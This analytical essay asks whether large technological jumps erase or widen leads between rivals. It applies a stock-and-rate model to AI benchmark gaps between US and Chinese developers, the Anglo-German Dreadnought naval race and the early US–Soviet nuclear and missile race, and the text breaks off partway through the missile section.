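# Do Jumps in AI Capability Erase or Enlarge the Leads Between Competing Developers?

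## What a lead is, and how a jump can erase or enlarge it

A technological lead is how far one developer of a technology is ahead of another. The developers may be companies, laboratories or states, and the technology may be a warship, a computer chip or an AI model. Most leads change slowly, because the leader keeps improving what it has while its rivals copy it. Occasionally a technology jumps, advancing much further in one step than its earlier trend would suggest, and a lead can then change within months. The jump may erase the lead by making the leader's equipment and skills obsolete, so that everyone starts again from nearly the same place. Or it may enlarge the lead, because only the leader has the money, people and experience to exploit the advance.

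Governments and forecasters need to know whether the next big advance in AI will erase or enlarge the leads between developers. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips is trying to protect such a lead, and a company that holds a model back for more safety tests is giving up some of its own. Both are acting on a guess about how much of the lead will remain after the next large advance. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, gave a common argument for watching the gap. The length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and two or three more years of that trend would produce AI that does work which takes people months or years. The gap therefore "changes who controls the future", in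 scaling01's view.

A *capability jump* is a single advance well above the previous trend. A jump is a *reset* if it shrinks or removes the leader's advantage, and *entrenchment* if it preserves or widens that advantage.

A *lead* can be measured in capability, as how much better the leader's product is on a given date, or in time, as how many months the follower needs to catch up. In data up to October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) trailed the best models by three months on average. That gap was about 7 points on Epoch's capability index, roughly the distance between OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5.

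A lead measured in capability and the same lead measured in time can move in opposite directions when the pace of progress changes. A follower that trails by 6 points and gains 12 points a year is half a year behind. If the lead grows to 10 points and the follower starts gaining 30 points a year, it is further behind in capability but only four months behind in time.

### Stock and building rate

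A simple model helps to separate the two things that decide what a jump does. Each competitor has a stock of something useful that it has already accumulated, such as ships, warheads, chips or trained engineers. Each also has a building rate, the speed at which it can produce the new thing. The jump makes a share *d* of the old stock worthless. A competitor's position *t* years later is then

position = (1 − *d*) × old stock + building rate × *t*

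Suppose, for illustration, that the leader holds 50 units and the follower 20, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. A jump then destroys nine tenths of the old stock's value, so *d* is 0.9. The leader keeps 5 units and the follower 2. If the leader then builds 6 units a year and the follower 3, they have 35 and 17 after five years. If both build 6, they have 35 and 32, and the lead has almost gone.

| What happens | Leader after five years | Follower after five years | Ratio |
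|---|---|---|---|
| No jump; they build 6 and 3 a year | 80 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Jump with *d* = 0.9; they build 6 and 3 | 35 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Jump with *d* = 0.9; both build 6 | 35 | 32 | 1.1 |
| Jump with *d* = 0.9; they build 9 and 3 | 50 | 17 | 2.9 |
| Jump with *d* = 0.9; they build 6 and 3, follower starts a year late | 35 | 14 | 2.5 |

The final ratio is always a weighted average of the ratio of the old stocks and the ratio of the building rates. A larger *d* gives the stocks less weight, and when the jump is complete and *d* is 1, the final ratio is simply the ratio of building rates. A jump therefore favours the follower only if the leader's margin in building is smaller than its margin in stock. In the fourth row, the leader's stock is only two and a half times as large as its rival's, but it builds three times as fast, so it gains from a jump that wipes out the old stocks.

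Jumps matter most when the follower can build faster than the leader. After a jump, the time the follower needs to catch up is (1 − *d*) × (difference in stocks) ÷ (difference in rates). For example, a follower that builds 8 units a year against the leader's 6 would need 15 years to close a gap of 30 units without a jump, but a year and a half after a jump with *d* = 0.9.

The formula assumes that both sides start building on the same day, but the developer that makes the jump usually has a head start. The last row of the table delays the follower by one year, and that alone restores the old ratio of 2.5. The formula also assumes that both sides lose the same share of their stock, although a developer that had invested most heavily in the old way may lose more. Finally, it keeps the rates constant. A jump may speed up the leader's building, as it would if AI systems took over the work of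 improving AI, and knowledge that leaks to rivals may speed up theirs.

A competitor's *d* and its building rate are separate, and it is easy to study one and forget the other. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two breaks in the technology of anticancer drug discovery, argues that one needs to know both how far established firms' old skills lost value and whether those firms could acquire the new skills.

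### What economists expect of leaders and followers

In 1986, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson named the two ends of the scale for *d* in a paper on technological discontinuities, advances so large that no improvement to the older technology can keep it competitive. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, quote their definitions. A *competence-destroying* discontinuity requires "new skills, abilities and knowledge" to develop and make the product. A *competence-enhancing* one builds on know-how that existing firms have. Tushman and Anderson expected the first kind to bring in new firms and change the ranking, and the second kind to strengthen the firms already on top. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they tested this on airlines, cement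 and minicomputers and found support for it, though the airlines had no competence-destroying change.

Some of a firm's assets can keep their value through a jump that makes its technical skill obsolete. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which already had a reputation among hospitals for quality and service. Makers of electromechanical calculators lost the value of their repair and sales networks as well as their engineering, because electronic calculators needed no servicing and sold through ordinary office retailers. Rothaermel and Hill followed established firms in four industries over 26 years and found broad support for the idea that, after a competence-destroying change, these firms as a group do worse if newcomers can buy the supporting assets on the open market, and better if those assets are specialised and hard to copy. One therefore has to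 estimate *d* separately for each part of a stock. A new way of training AI models may make a laboratory's old model worthless but leave its data centres as useful as before.

The building rate depends partly on how much each side wants the new product, and economists disagree about how strong the leader's incentive is. In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an outsider does, because part of the monopolist's profit from the new product replaces profit it was already making from the old one. Suppose buyers take 100 units minus the price, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by selling 20 units at 80, for a profit of 400. If a new process cut the cost to 40, the monopolist would sell 30 units at 70 and earn 900, so the invention would be worth only 500 to it. In a competitive industry, where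 the price is 60 and buyers take 40 units, the inventor of the same process could charge firms a royalty of 20 a unit and collect 800.

Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent in the monopolist's market, so his monopolist faces no threat. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982, in an argument that Gilbert (2006) restated in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. The established firm and a newcomer bid for a patent on the new process, and the higher bidder wins. In the same invented market, a newcomer with the patent would undercut the old firm at just below 60 and earn about 800. The old firm would earn 900 with the patent and nothing without it, so it outbids the newcomer and keeps its monopoly. This happens because a monopoly generally earns more than two competitors earn between them, so the monopolist stands to lose more than the newcomer stands to gain.

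That advantage disappears when the invention is large enough. If the new process cuts the cost to 10, the best price for its owner is 55, which is below what the old process costs, so the old process no longer limits the price. Both bidders then value the patent at 2,025. Economists call such an invention *drastic*. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum added uncertainty, so that spending more raises the chance of a discovery without guaranteeing it. In her model, Arrow's effect returns when the invention is drastic, and the established firm spends less than its challenger. In these models, small improvements tend to entrench a leader, while large ones, the kind that count as jumps, give the challenger more of a chance.

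This argument may not apply directly to AI. A laboratory that makes a jump gets a head start and whatever secrecy it can keep, but no exclusive right to the result. A leading laboratory is also not the kind of monopolist Arrow had in mind. He wrote that, for his argument, a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge with their own innovations is closer to competition. A laboratory whose rivals are months behind has little to gain from protecting its old model.

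Other models deal with when a follower will keep competing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies two firms racing for a patent that only one of them can win. If a firm's chance of discovery depends only on its experience, and the race cannot be profitable for both firms, even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out at the beginning. The follower might have won by luck, but it knows it will never become the favourite.

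Two changes to the model can keep the follower in the race. The first splits the research into stages, so that a lucky preliminary discovery puts the trailing firm ahead and may even drive the former leader out. The second lets each firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. In this version, each firm can rest, take one step, or sprint, which means taking two steps at more than double the cost of one. A follower two or more steps behind gives up. A follower one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits, and the leader sometimes sprints to guard against being overtaken. When the firms are level and near the finish, both sprint. As the delay shrinks towards zero, a lead of any size becomes decisive again. A larger prize makes overtaking more likely.

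Later work gives more mixed results. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003) in which past research keeps producing results by itself, so a leader can rely on what it already knows while the follower outspends it to catch up. Gilbert also reports a result by Jan Boone (2000): when competition is strong, the most efficient firm values a new process most and tends to stay ahead, but when competition is weak, the laggard values it most. The same three factors still matter across these theories: how much of the stock survives, which firm values the innovation more, and whether a follower has a realistic way to take the lead.

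### Measuring a lead in AI

AI capability has to be estimated indirectly, usually from benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers and outside groups run on new models. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and most models have been tested on only some of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark results into one score, using a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

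The index rests on one formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Every model has a capability, which is its ECI, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit every score it has collected, and reports a 90% range around each model's ECI. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is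 at 150.

Only the differences between models' scores on the index are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the "time horizon" published by the evaluation group METR when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The index is a natural tool for spotting jumps, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, lists detecting sudden accelerations among the index's uses.

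A gap in scores can be converted into time in two ways. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. In the illustration above, the leader is at 35 after five years and the follower is at 17. The leader passed 17 three years earlier, so the backward-looking gap is three years. The follower gains 3 units a year and needs 18 more, so the forward-looking gap is six years.

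Scaling01 calculated the gap both ways for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. Its preliminary ECI was 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro. Measured from the release dates of those two models, the gap is 4.4 to 5.3 months. Measured between straight lines fitted to each country's best models, it is 6.1 months. Scaling01 prefers the lines because they show whether a gap is growing, but concedes that they hide breaks in a trend. This is a serious drawback for studying jumps, since a jump is a break in the trend.

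The target for the forward-looking gap was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that scaling01 put at about 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, and scaling01 reports a gap of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14, counted from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Counted from the release of Kimi K3, the gap is under eight months, which better measures how long the follower still needs and is still longer than the backward-looking gap.

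The choice of index matters more than either convention. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Even within the ECI, points convert only roughly into months, because models arrive in steps. Epoch's figures for the average lag of open-weight models, 7 points and three months, would imply progress of 28 points a year, which is faster than the steepest line scaling01 fitted to any laboratory, 25 points a year for Anthropic.

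A deeper objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Test scores can rank models, as a maths exam can rank pupils, but a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. Epoch holds that the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equal spacing comes from the shape of the curve in the ECI's formula, and curves of other shapes fit the data about as well.

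Lewis does not think the shape of the curve matters much for the broad picture. He worries more that people write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the measure changes along with the models. The ECI and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, just when reasoning models appeared. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out at the same time, and they separate models more sharply than the older tests did. The new tests may therefore explain part of the acceleration, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

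Time horizons are measured in familiar units, but they have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which almost nobody believes. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is a little more than one doubling. Whether an advance counts as a jump can therefore depend on the scale, and a claim that one occurred is safer when different kinds of measures agree.

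The objection matters less for a lead measured in time. A backward-looking gap dated from the releases on either side depends only on the order of the models, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 unchanged. Trend lines and forward-looking gaps need equal units, so they are less reliable. Ratios are the least reliable because they also need a true zero. A fleet of 35 ships is about twice the size of a fleet of 17, but the ECI's zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5 at 150 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Chips and researchers do have a true zero, so the stock-and-rate model suits an AI laboratory's resources better than its models' scores.

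## HMS Dreadnought, 1906: old battleships lost their value and Britain kept its lead

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a good first test of the stock-and-rate model because battleships are easy to count. In 1905 Britain had the world's largest navy, and its "two-power standard" aimed to keep more modern battleships than the next two navies combined. Germany had been building a fleet to challenge it since 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted two heavy ships for every three British ones, as Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. In December 1906 the Royal Navy put HMS *Dreadnought* into service. By 1914 the major navies measured their strength in ships of its type, and older battleships added little to the total.

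### What was new

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four heavy guns with a calibre (barrel width) of 12 inches and an assortment of smaller ones. According to John Abbatiello in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, the mixture of calibres made it hard to direct the ship's fire. He adds that piston steam engines gave 15 to 18 knots but needed long overhauls and might break down if the crew ran them at full speed for long.

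*Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and no medium guns. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, and it could sustain almost 21 knots. An older battleship that met it would face twice as many heavy guns and, being slower, could neither choose the range nor escape. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard annual on navies, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships.

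The Admiralty put *Dreadnought*'s price at £1.68 million, only a little more than the cost of a *Lord Nelson*, the last of the older type, at about £1.5 million. William White, a former head of naval design, thought the official figure far too low.

The jump also devalued infrastructure on land. Many slips, the sloping berths where yards build and launch hulls, were too small for such a large ship, as Seligmann notes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal, its short cut between the Baltic and the North Sea, and didn't finish until the summer of 1914.

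Britain's shipbuilding industry kept its value. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head), sped up *Dreadnought*'s construction by using guns and turrets prepared for other ships. Portsmouth Dockyard built it in about 14 months instead of the usual two years.

### From 25 ships ahead to one

Peter Suciu wrote in *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete* (The National Interest, 2020) that Britain led foreign navies by 25 first-class battleships when *Dreadnought* entered service, but by only one ship in the newest class. He gives no source for the 25 and does not make clear whether it was a lead over the nearest rival or over several navies together. The specialist histories by Bönker and Seligmann do not use the figure. It is safer to say that Britain was far ahead and Germany was not yet its closest rival. Kelley Ross reports in *Dreadnought*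 (2004) that the 1906 edition of *Jane's* ranked Germany fifth, behind Britain, the United States, France and Japan.

The second half of Suciu's claim is right for December 1906, but Britain then led by one ship to none. Germany's first equivalent, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. By then Britain had seven such ships: four battleships and three battlecruisers, which carried a battleship's heavy guns but had thinner armour and more speed. The United States completed its first two in early 1910. The fleets were therefore never equal, even counting only the new ships.

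### Did Fisher throw away Britain's advantage?

Critics have long accused Fisher of resetting the naval race when Britain had the most to lose. The historian John Brooks made the case in detail in 2007. The Admiralty's traditional policy had been to let other navies innovate and then outbuild them. In Brooks's account, Britain's position in early 1905 was strong and improving. Only the Americans were working towards an all-big-gun battleship, and theirs was small and progressing rather slowly. The Germans considered no design with more than four 11-inch guns until they heard about *Dreadnought*. Britain could have improved its existing type a little further and delayed the race.

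Fisher's defenders reply that someone else was about to make the jump. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American officer proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. The American and Japanese navies were also planning all-big-gun ships. The naval historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board in 2024, adds that the German naval office had been looking at such ships since 1904. He cites research by Dirk Nottelmann, who thinks Britain's *Lord Nelson* class provoked the German designs. If Nottelmann is right, Brooks is wrong about Germany, Britain's most important rival.

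This reply is stronger for the guns than for the engines. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, neither the Americans nor the Japanese intended a break with the past. The American *South Carolina* was an older type of hull with its guns rearranged, and it could sail with older battleships. *Dreadnought* differed because its turbines made it faster. A foreign ship with more guns but the old speed would have devalued existing fleets less, so other navies were probably heading for a smaller jump than the one Fisher made.

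The defenders also argue that Britain could risk starting again because it could build faster. In 1908 the Admiralty put Britain's maximum output at six battleships a year, each ready two years after the order, while German yards took 36 to 40 months. That speed made Fisher's jump fairly safe, but it also supports Brooks, because it made waiting fairly safe too. *South Carolina* took more than three years to build, so a British yard that started a year later and worked at its normal pace would still have finished first.

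### Did Fisher intend a revolution in battleships?

Arthur Marder, whose work dominated the subject for decades, thought that Fisher built *Dreadnought* to meet the threat from Germany and put it at the centre of his reforms. Later historians have doubted both points, and Angus Ross surveys their arguments in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* (2010). Jon Sumida argued that Britain could no longer pay for every kind of warship it wanted, so Fisher looked for a cheaper way to stay ahead. Nicholas Lambert added that Fisher wanted submarines and torpedo craft to guard the waters around Britain while squadrons of fast, heavily armed cruisers protected the empire and its trade. Charles Fairbanks described *Dreadnought* as a by-product of a failed revolution in cruisers.

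Fisher's words and orders give this view some support. In May 1904 he wrote that torpedoes and submarines had destroyed the battleship's one real function. The navy's plans for 1905 included four large cruisers, later cut to three, and only one battleship.

Angus Ross suggests that Fisher rushed the battleship to prove turbines and a single calibre of heavy gun in a type of ship that sceptics respected. A private company had designed the cruisers, whereas Portsmouth was a naval yard that Fisher knew well and could push. But the first of the cruisers, later called battlecruisers, was not ready for trials until autumn 1908, about two years after *Dreadnought*. Meanwhile the Admiralty had to order ships, and the battleship was the only proven new design. If this is right, Britain reset the race in battleships partly by accident.

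Wright disagrees about the goal. He finds in Fisher's official papers of 1904 to 1907 a plan to merge the two types into one fast, well-armoured battleship. A design sketch of December 1905 had ten 12-inch guns, armour much like *Dreadnought*'s and a speed of 24 knots. Fisher's committee on warship design rejected it because the ship would have been about a quarter heavier than *Dreadnought*, and the navy could have bought only three for the price of four *Dreadnoughts*. The committee also did not want to make *Dreadnought* obsolete until Britain had enough modern ships. This second reason is close to Arrow's argument that a leader gains less than an outsider from an invention that replaces the leader's own product.

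Fisher left plenty of room for this dispute over his intentions. Wright's earlier article (2021) quotes his rule to "NEVER EXPLAIN". The dispute matters more for judging Fisher than for judging the jump, since Germany had to respond to the ships Britain built whatever he had intended.

### The race, year by year

Kelley Ross lists the new battleships and battlecruisers by programme year, the year of the building plan each ship belonged to. Adding them up gives these totals.

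| Programme year | Britain | Germany | British total | German total | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 1910 | 7 | 4 | 27 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 32 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 1912 | 5 | 2 | 37 | 23 | 1.6 |
| 1913 | 5 | 5 | 42 | 28 | 1.5 |

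For three years the race went roughly as Fisher's critics feared. The German parliament approved three large ships a year in 1906 and raised the rate to four in 1908. Britain's new Liberal government wanted to save money for social reform and cut its orders to two in 1908. From 1906 to 1908, Germany ordered nine ships and Britain eight. Using a slightly wider count, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament in July 1909 that Germany had provided for 14 heavy ships since late 1905 and Britain for 12 (Hansard, 1909).

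By the end of 1908 the British lead in orders was only three ships. If both countries had kept to that year's rates, with Germany ordering four and Britain two, Germany would have drawn level in a year and a half. Britain's shipyards could have delivered six a year throughout. A country's building rate depends on how many ships its government is willing to order as well as how many its yards can build.

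A mistaken estimate of how fast Germany could build battleships changed the British government's mind. In late 1908 the Admiralty learned that Germany had promised contracts for two ships months ahead of schedule. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 of the new ships by spring 1912, against Britain's 18. They now feared Germany would have 17 and thought 21 possible. Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, believed that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each within three years. The admirals on the Admiralty's board threatened to resign, and the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The government eventually agreed to eight ships for 1909.

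The intelligence about the contracts was right, as Tirpitz admitted in March 1909. But the two ships did not enter service early, and Germany had only ten of the new type in spring 1912. The Admiralty knew fairly well how many ships Germany had but badly overestimated how fast it built them. Seligmann traces the error to what British observers could see. They had toured the excellent shipyards and watched Krupp expand its gun factories, but they paid little attention to the navy's habit of changing designs during construction, or to the armour plate, which came late from a group of suppliers with a near-monopoly.

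From 1909 to 1913, Britain ordered 30 ships and Germany 19. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 in service and Germany 17. Bönker, who also counts ships under construction, gives 45 and 26. By either count the ratio was about 1.7 to 1, so Germany had not reached the two-thirds of Britain's strength that Tirpitz wanted. The totals in Kelley Ross's list are exactly three to two, but they include two ships that Germany never finished.

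### What the model makes of it

The old ships kept some of their value at first. If *Dreadnought* was worth two or three of them, as *Jane's* reckoned, the share of value they lost, *d* in the model, was between a half and two thirds. On that basis Suciu's 25 extra battleships, if the figure is right, were still worth 8 to 12 new ones in 1906, more than Britain's whole lead in new ships three years later. The old ships lost the rest of their value as new ships improved. Six of the eight ships that Britain ordered in 1909 had 13.5-inch guns, and the battleships of 1912 had 15-inch guns. By 1914, *d* for the ships of 1905 was probably close to 1, and *Dreadnought* itself was out of date.

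When *d* is near 1, the lead depends on new building and on who starts first. In August 1914 Britain had 12 more of the new ships than Germany. Half of that lead came from its head start, since it was already six ahead when *Nassau* entered service. The other half came from faster building over the next five years, when Britain completed about 4.6 ships a year and Germany 3.3. Britain built only 1.4 times as fast, but the head start raised the ratio of the two fleets to 1.7.

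The reset affected the navies below Britain more than it affected Britain. Kelley Ross ranks Germany second by 1914, ahead of the United States, Japan and France. Even Brazil had more powerful ships than *Dreadnought* by 1910, which it had bought from British yards.

### What the race cost

Germany spent heavily on its navy but remained second to Britain. Tirpitz's 1906 bill raised planned naval spending by 35%, and Germany's national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. A British wartime estimate put the cost of the fleet, its bases and the wider canal at about £300 million over 15 years. Germany's parliament resisted new taxes, and from 1912 the government gave priority to the army. Bönker concludes that the race "was decided almost as soon as it started". This is persuasive about money, but the orders of 1906 to 1908 show that Britain still had to decide to spend it. Holger Herwig went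 further in a 1991 article. According to a bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, he argued that Tirpitz's reasoning was illusory and brought Germany to bankruptcy.

Britain's continued lead was expensive too. According to Hansard (1910), McKenna asked Parliament in March 1910 for £40.6 million for the navy, a total he himself called "gigantic". The Irish MP John Dillon protested that year that the shipbuilding vote had risen by £4.6 million in twelve months. To pay for the ships and for social reform, the government had proposed new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909. The House of Lords rejected it, which caused a constitutional crisis and an election in which the Liberals lost their majority.

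Some of this spending would have happened without Germany. Bönker notes that Britain also built ships to defend its empire, and that many historians of the Royal Navy now give the race with Germany a smaller role in its policy. Germany's influence is clearer in where Britain stationed its ships. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, by then the minister for the navy, brought ships home from Gibraltar and Malta to contain the German fleet in the North Sea, according to Mental Floss. He also proposed a "naval holiday", in which both countries would stop building for a time. He argued that for every three battleships Germany did not build, Britain would build five fewer. Germany declined the offer, which Bönker regards as propaganda.

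## The atomic bomb and the long-range missile, 1945 to 1962

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for 49 months, whereas Britain had been the only country with a ship like *Dreadnought* for 34. American scientists tested the first bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. The next two jumps were the hydrogen bomb, which made a single weapon hundreds of times more powerful, and the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which cut the travel time between the two countries from many hours by bomber to about half an hour.

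| Jump | First | Second | Time the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months |
| ICBM, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |

### How the Soviet Union built a bomb in four years

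A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. It needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, but making that much takes mines, chemical plants and large reactors.

Soviet physicists had worked on an atomic bomb since 1942 with few resources. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and put Lavrenti Beria, his secret-police chief, in charge. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had already supplied a design, and the device that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Beria telephoned an observer who had seen American tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" Burr (2009), drawing on the historian David Holloway, estimates that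 espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

Espionage helped least with the slowest part of the work. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that gives no source for the figures, reports that Soviet scientists had two and a half years to build a bomb and that trouble with the plutonium reactor delayed them by another 18 months. They were also short of good uranium. Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the United States and Britain had bought up the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2% uranium. The CIA (1954) later estimated that most ore from Eastern Europe contained 0.03 to 0.3% uranium and thought that only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output.

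Steury lists three other kinds of help to the Soviet project. The American government published an official account of its own project in 1945. German specialists moved to the Soviet Union, where a team under Nikolaus Riehl made uranium metal near Moscow. Soviet leaders also knew that a bomb would work. The Americans had funded several ways of making bomb material at once because they didn't know which would succeed, but Soviet planners could give priority to one that had already worked.

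This help let the Soviet Union, a poorer country badly damaged by war, keep up with the American pace. The United States took 31 months to get from its first working reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and had its first bomb 32 months later.

### What American officials expected

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who ran the wartime project, made the best forecast. They wrote in a September 1944 memorandum that any nation with good technical resources could catch up with the United States in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, thought it would more likely take 20 years.

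The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as its analysts did more work. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test and again, according to Burr, three days before President Truman announced it. British intelligence forecast January 1951, which was closer but still more than a year late.

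Prewar surveys showed little good uranium in the Soviet Union, so the analysts concluded that the programme had to be small. They trusted the surveys over contrary evidence from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany, which was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had one plausible use, extracting uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied as much as 60 tons of uranium a month.

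In June 1947 the analysts made one calculation that came close to the date of the Soviet test. They assumed that the Soviet Union had just started a small reactor and would then move as fast as the Americans had, which gave January 1950 as "the absolute lower limit". Steury concludes that American experience was no guide to the Soviet timetable. But the American pace would have predicted the test almost to the month if the analysts had known that the Soviet reactor was already six months old. They estimated the building rate well but got the starting date wrong, whereas the British in 1909 knew roughly how many ships Germany had but misjudged how fast it could build more.

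After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's forecast had been off by only a few months. That was roughly true of the earliest date in the forecast, but the date the agency had called most probable was nearly four years too late.

### Which hydrogen bomb counts

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusion, in which light atoms join. In the design both countries eventually adopted, a fission bomb goes off first, and its radiation compresses and ignites a separate stage of fusion fuel. The hydrogen bomb therefore built on the skills and materials of the fission bomb, which makes it closer to a competence-enhancing change than a competence-destroying one.

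The three candidate tests were very different. In November 1952 the United States exploded a two-stage device with a force of 10.4 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), about 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. It weighed more than 70 tons and needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid, so no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet device of August 1953 was small enough for a bomber but yielded only about 0.4 megatons, most of it from fission. Its single-stage design, with layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core, could not be scaled up much. In November 1955 a Soviet bomber dropped a two-stage weapon of 1.6 megatons.

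Historians who count any bomb that uses fusion put the gap between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs at nine months, while those who require two stages put it at three years. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians, who wrote that the Soviet weapon came "a scant nine months" after the American test. Vaynman and Williams (2005) also credit both countries with hydrogen bombs by 1953 and describe these as roughly 1,000 times more powerful than fission weapons, but the Soviet device of that year was only about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb.

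A third standard is having a weapon the country could use. The first large American hydrogen bombs came off the production line in October 1954, according to the warhead list in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). By that measure the Soviet Union was at least a year behind. But the United States did not drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft until May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. The three-year gap is the best measure of the time between the two sides' mastery of the new principle, but the shorter gap is a better guide to the danger each side faced.

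The jump shows most clearly in the total explosive power of the American stockpile, which rose from 50 megatons in 1952 to 2,880 in 1955, while the number of weapons did not quite triple (Department of Energy, 1993).

### The missile, where the Soviet Union was first

In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew an ICBM, the R-7, over its full range. In October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The American Atlas missile first flew its full range in November 1958.

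The Soviet Union had more reason to hurry. It had no bases near American territory and few bombers that could reach the United States. Norris and Cochran count only 121 even in 1960. The United States had bases around the Soviet Union and a huge bomber fleet. Norris (2013) writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that many Air Force officers saw missiles as a diversion from the bombers they cared about. The United States was in a position much like that of Arrow's monopolist.

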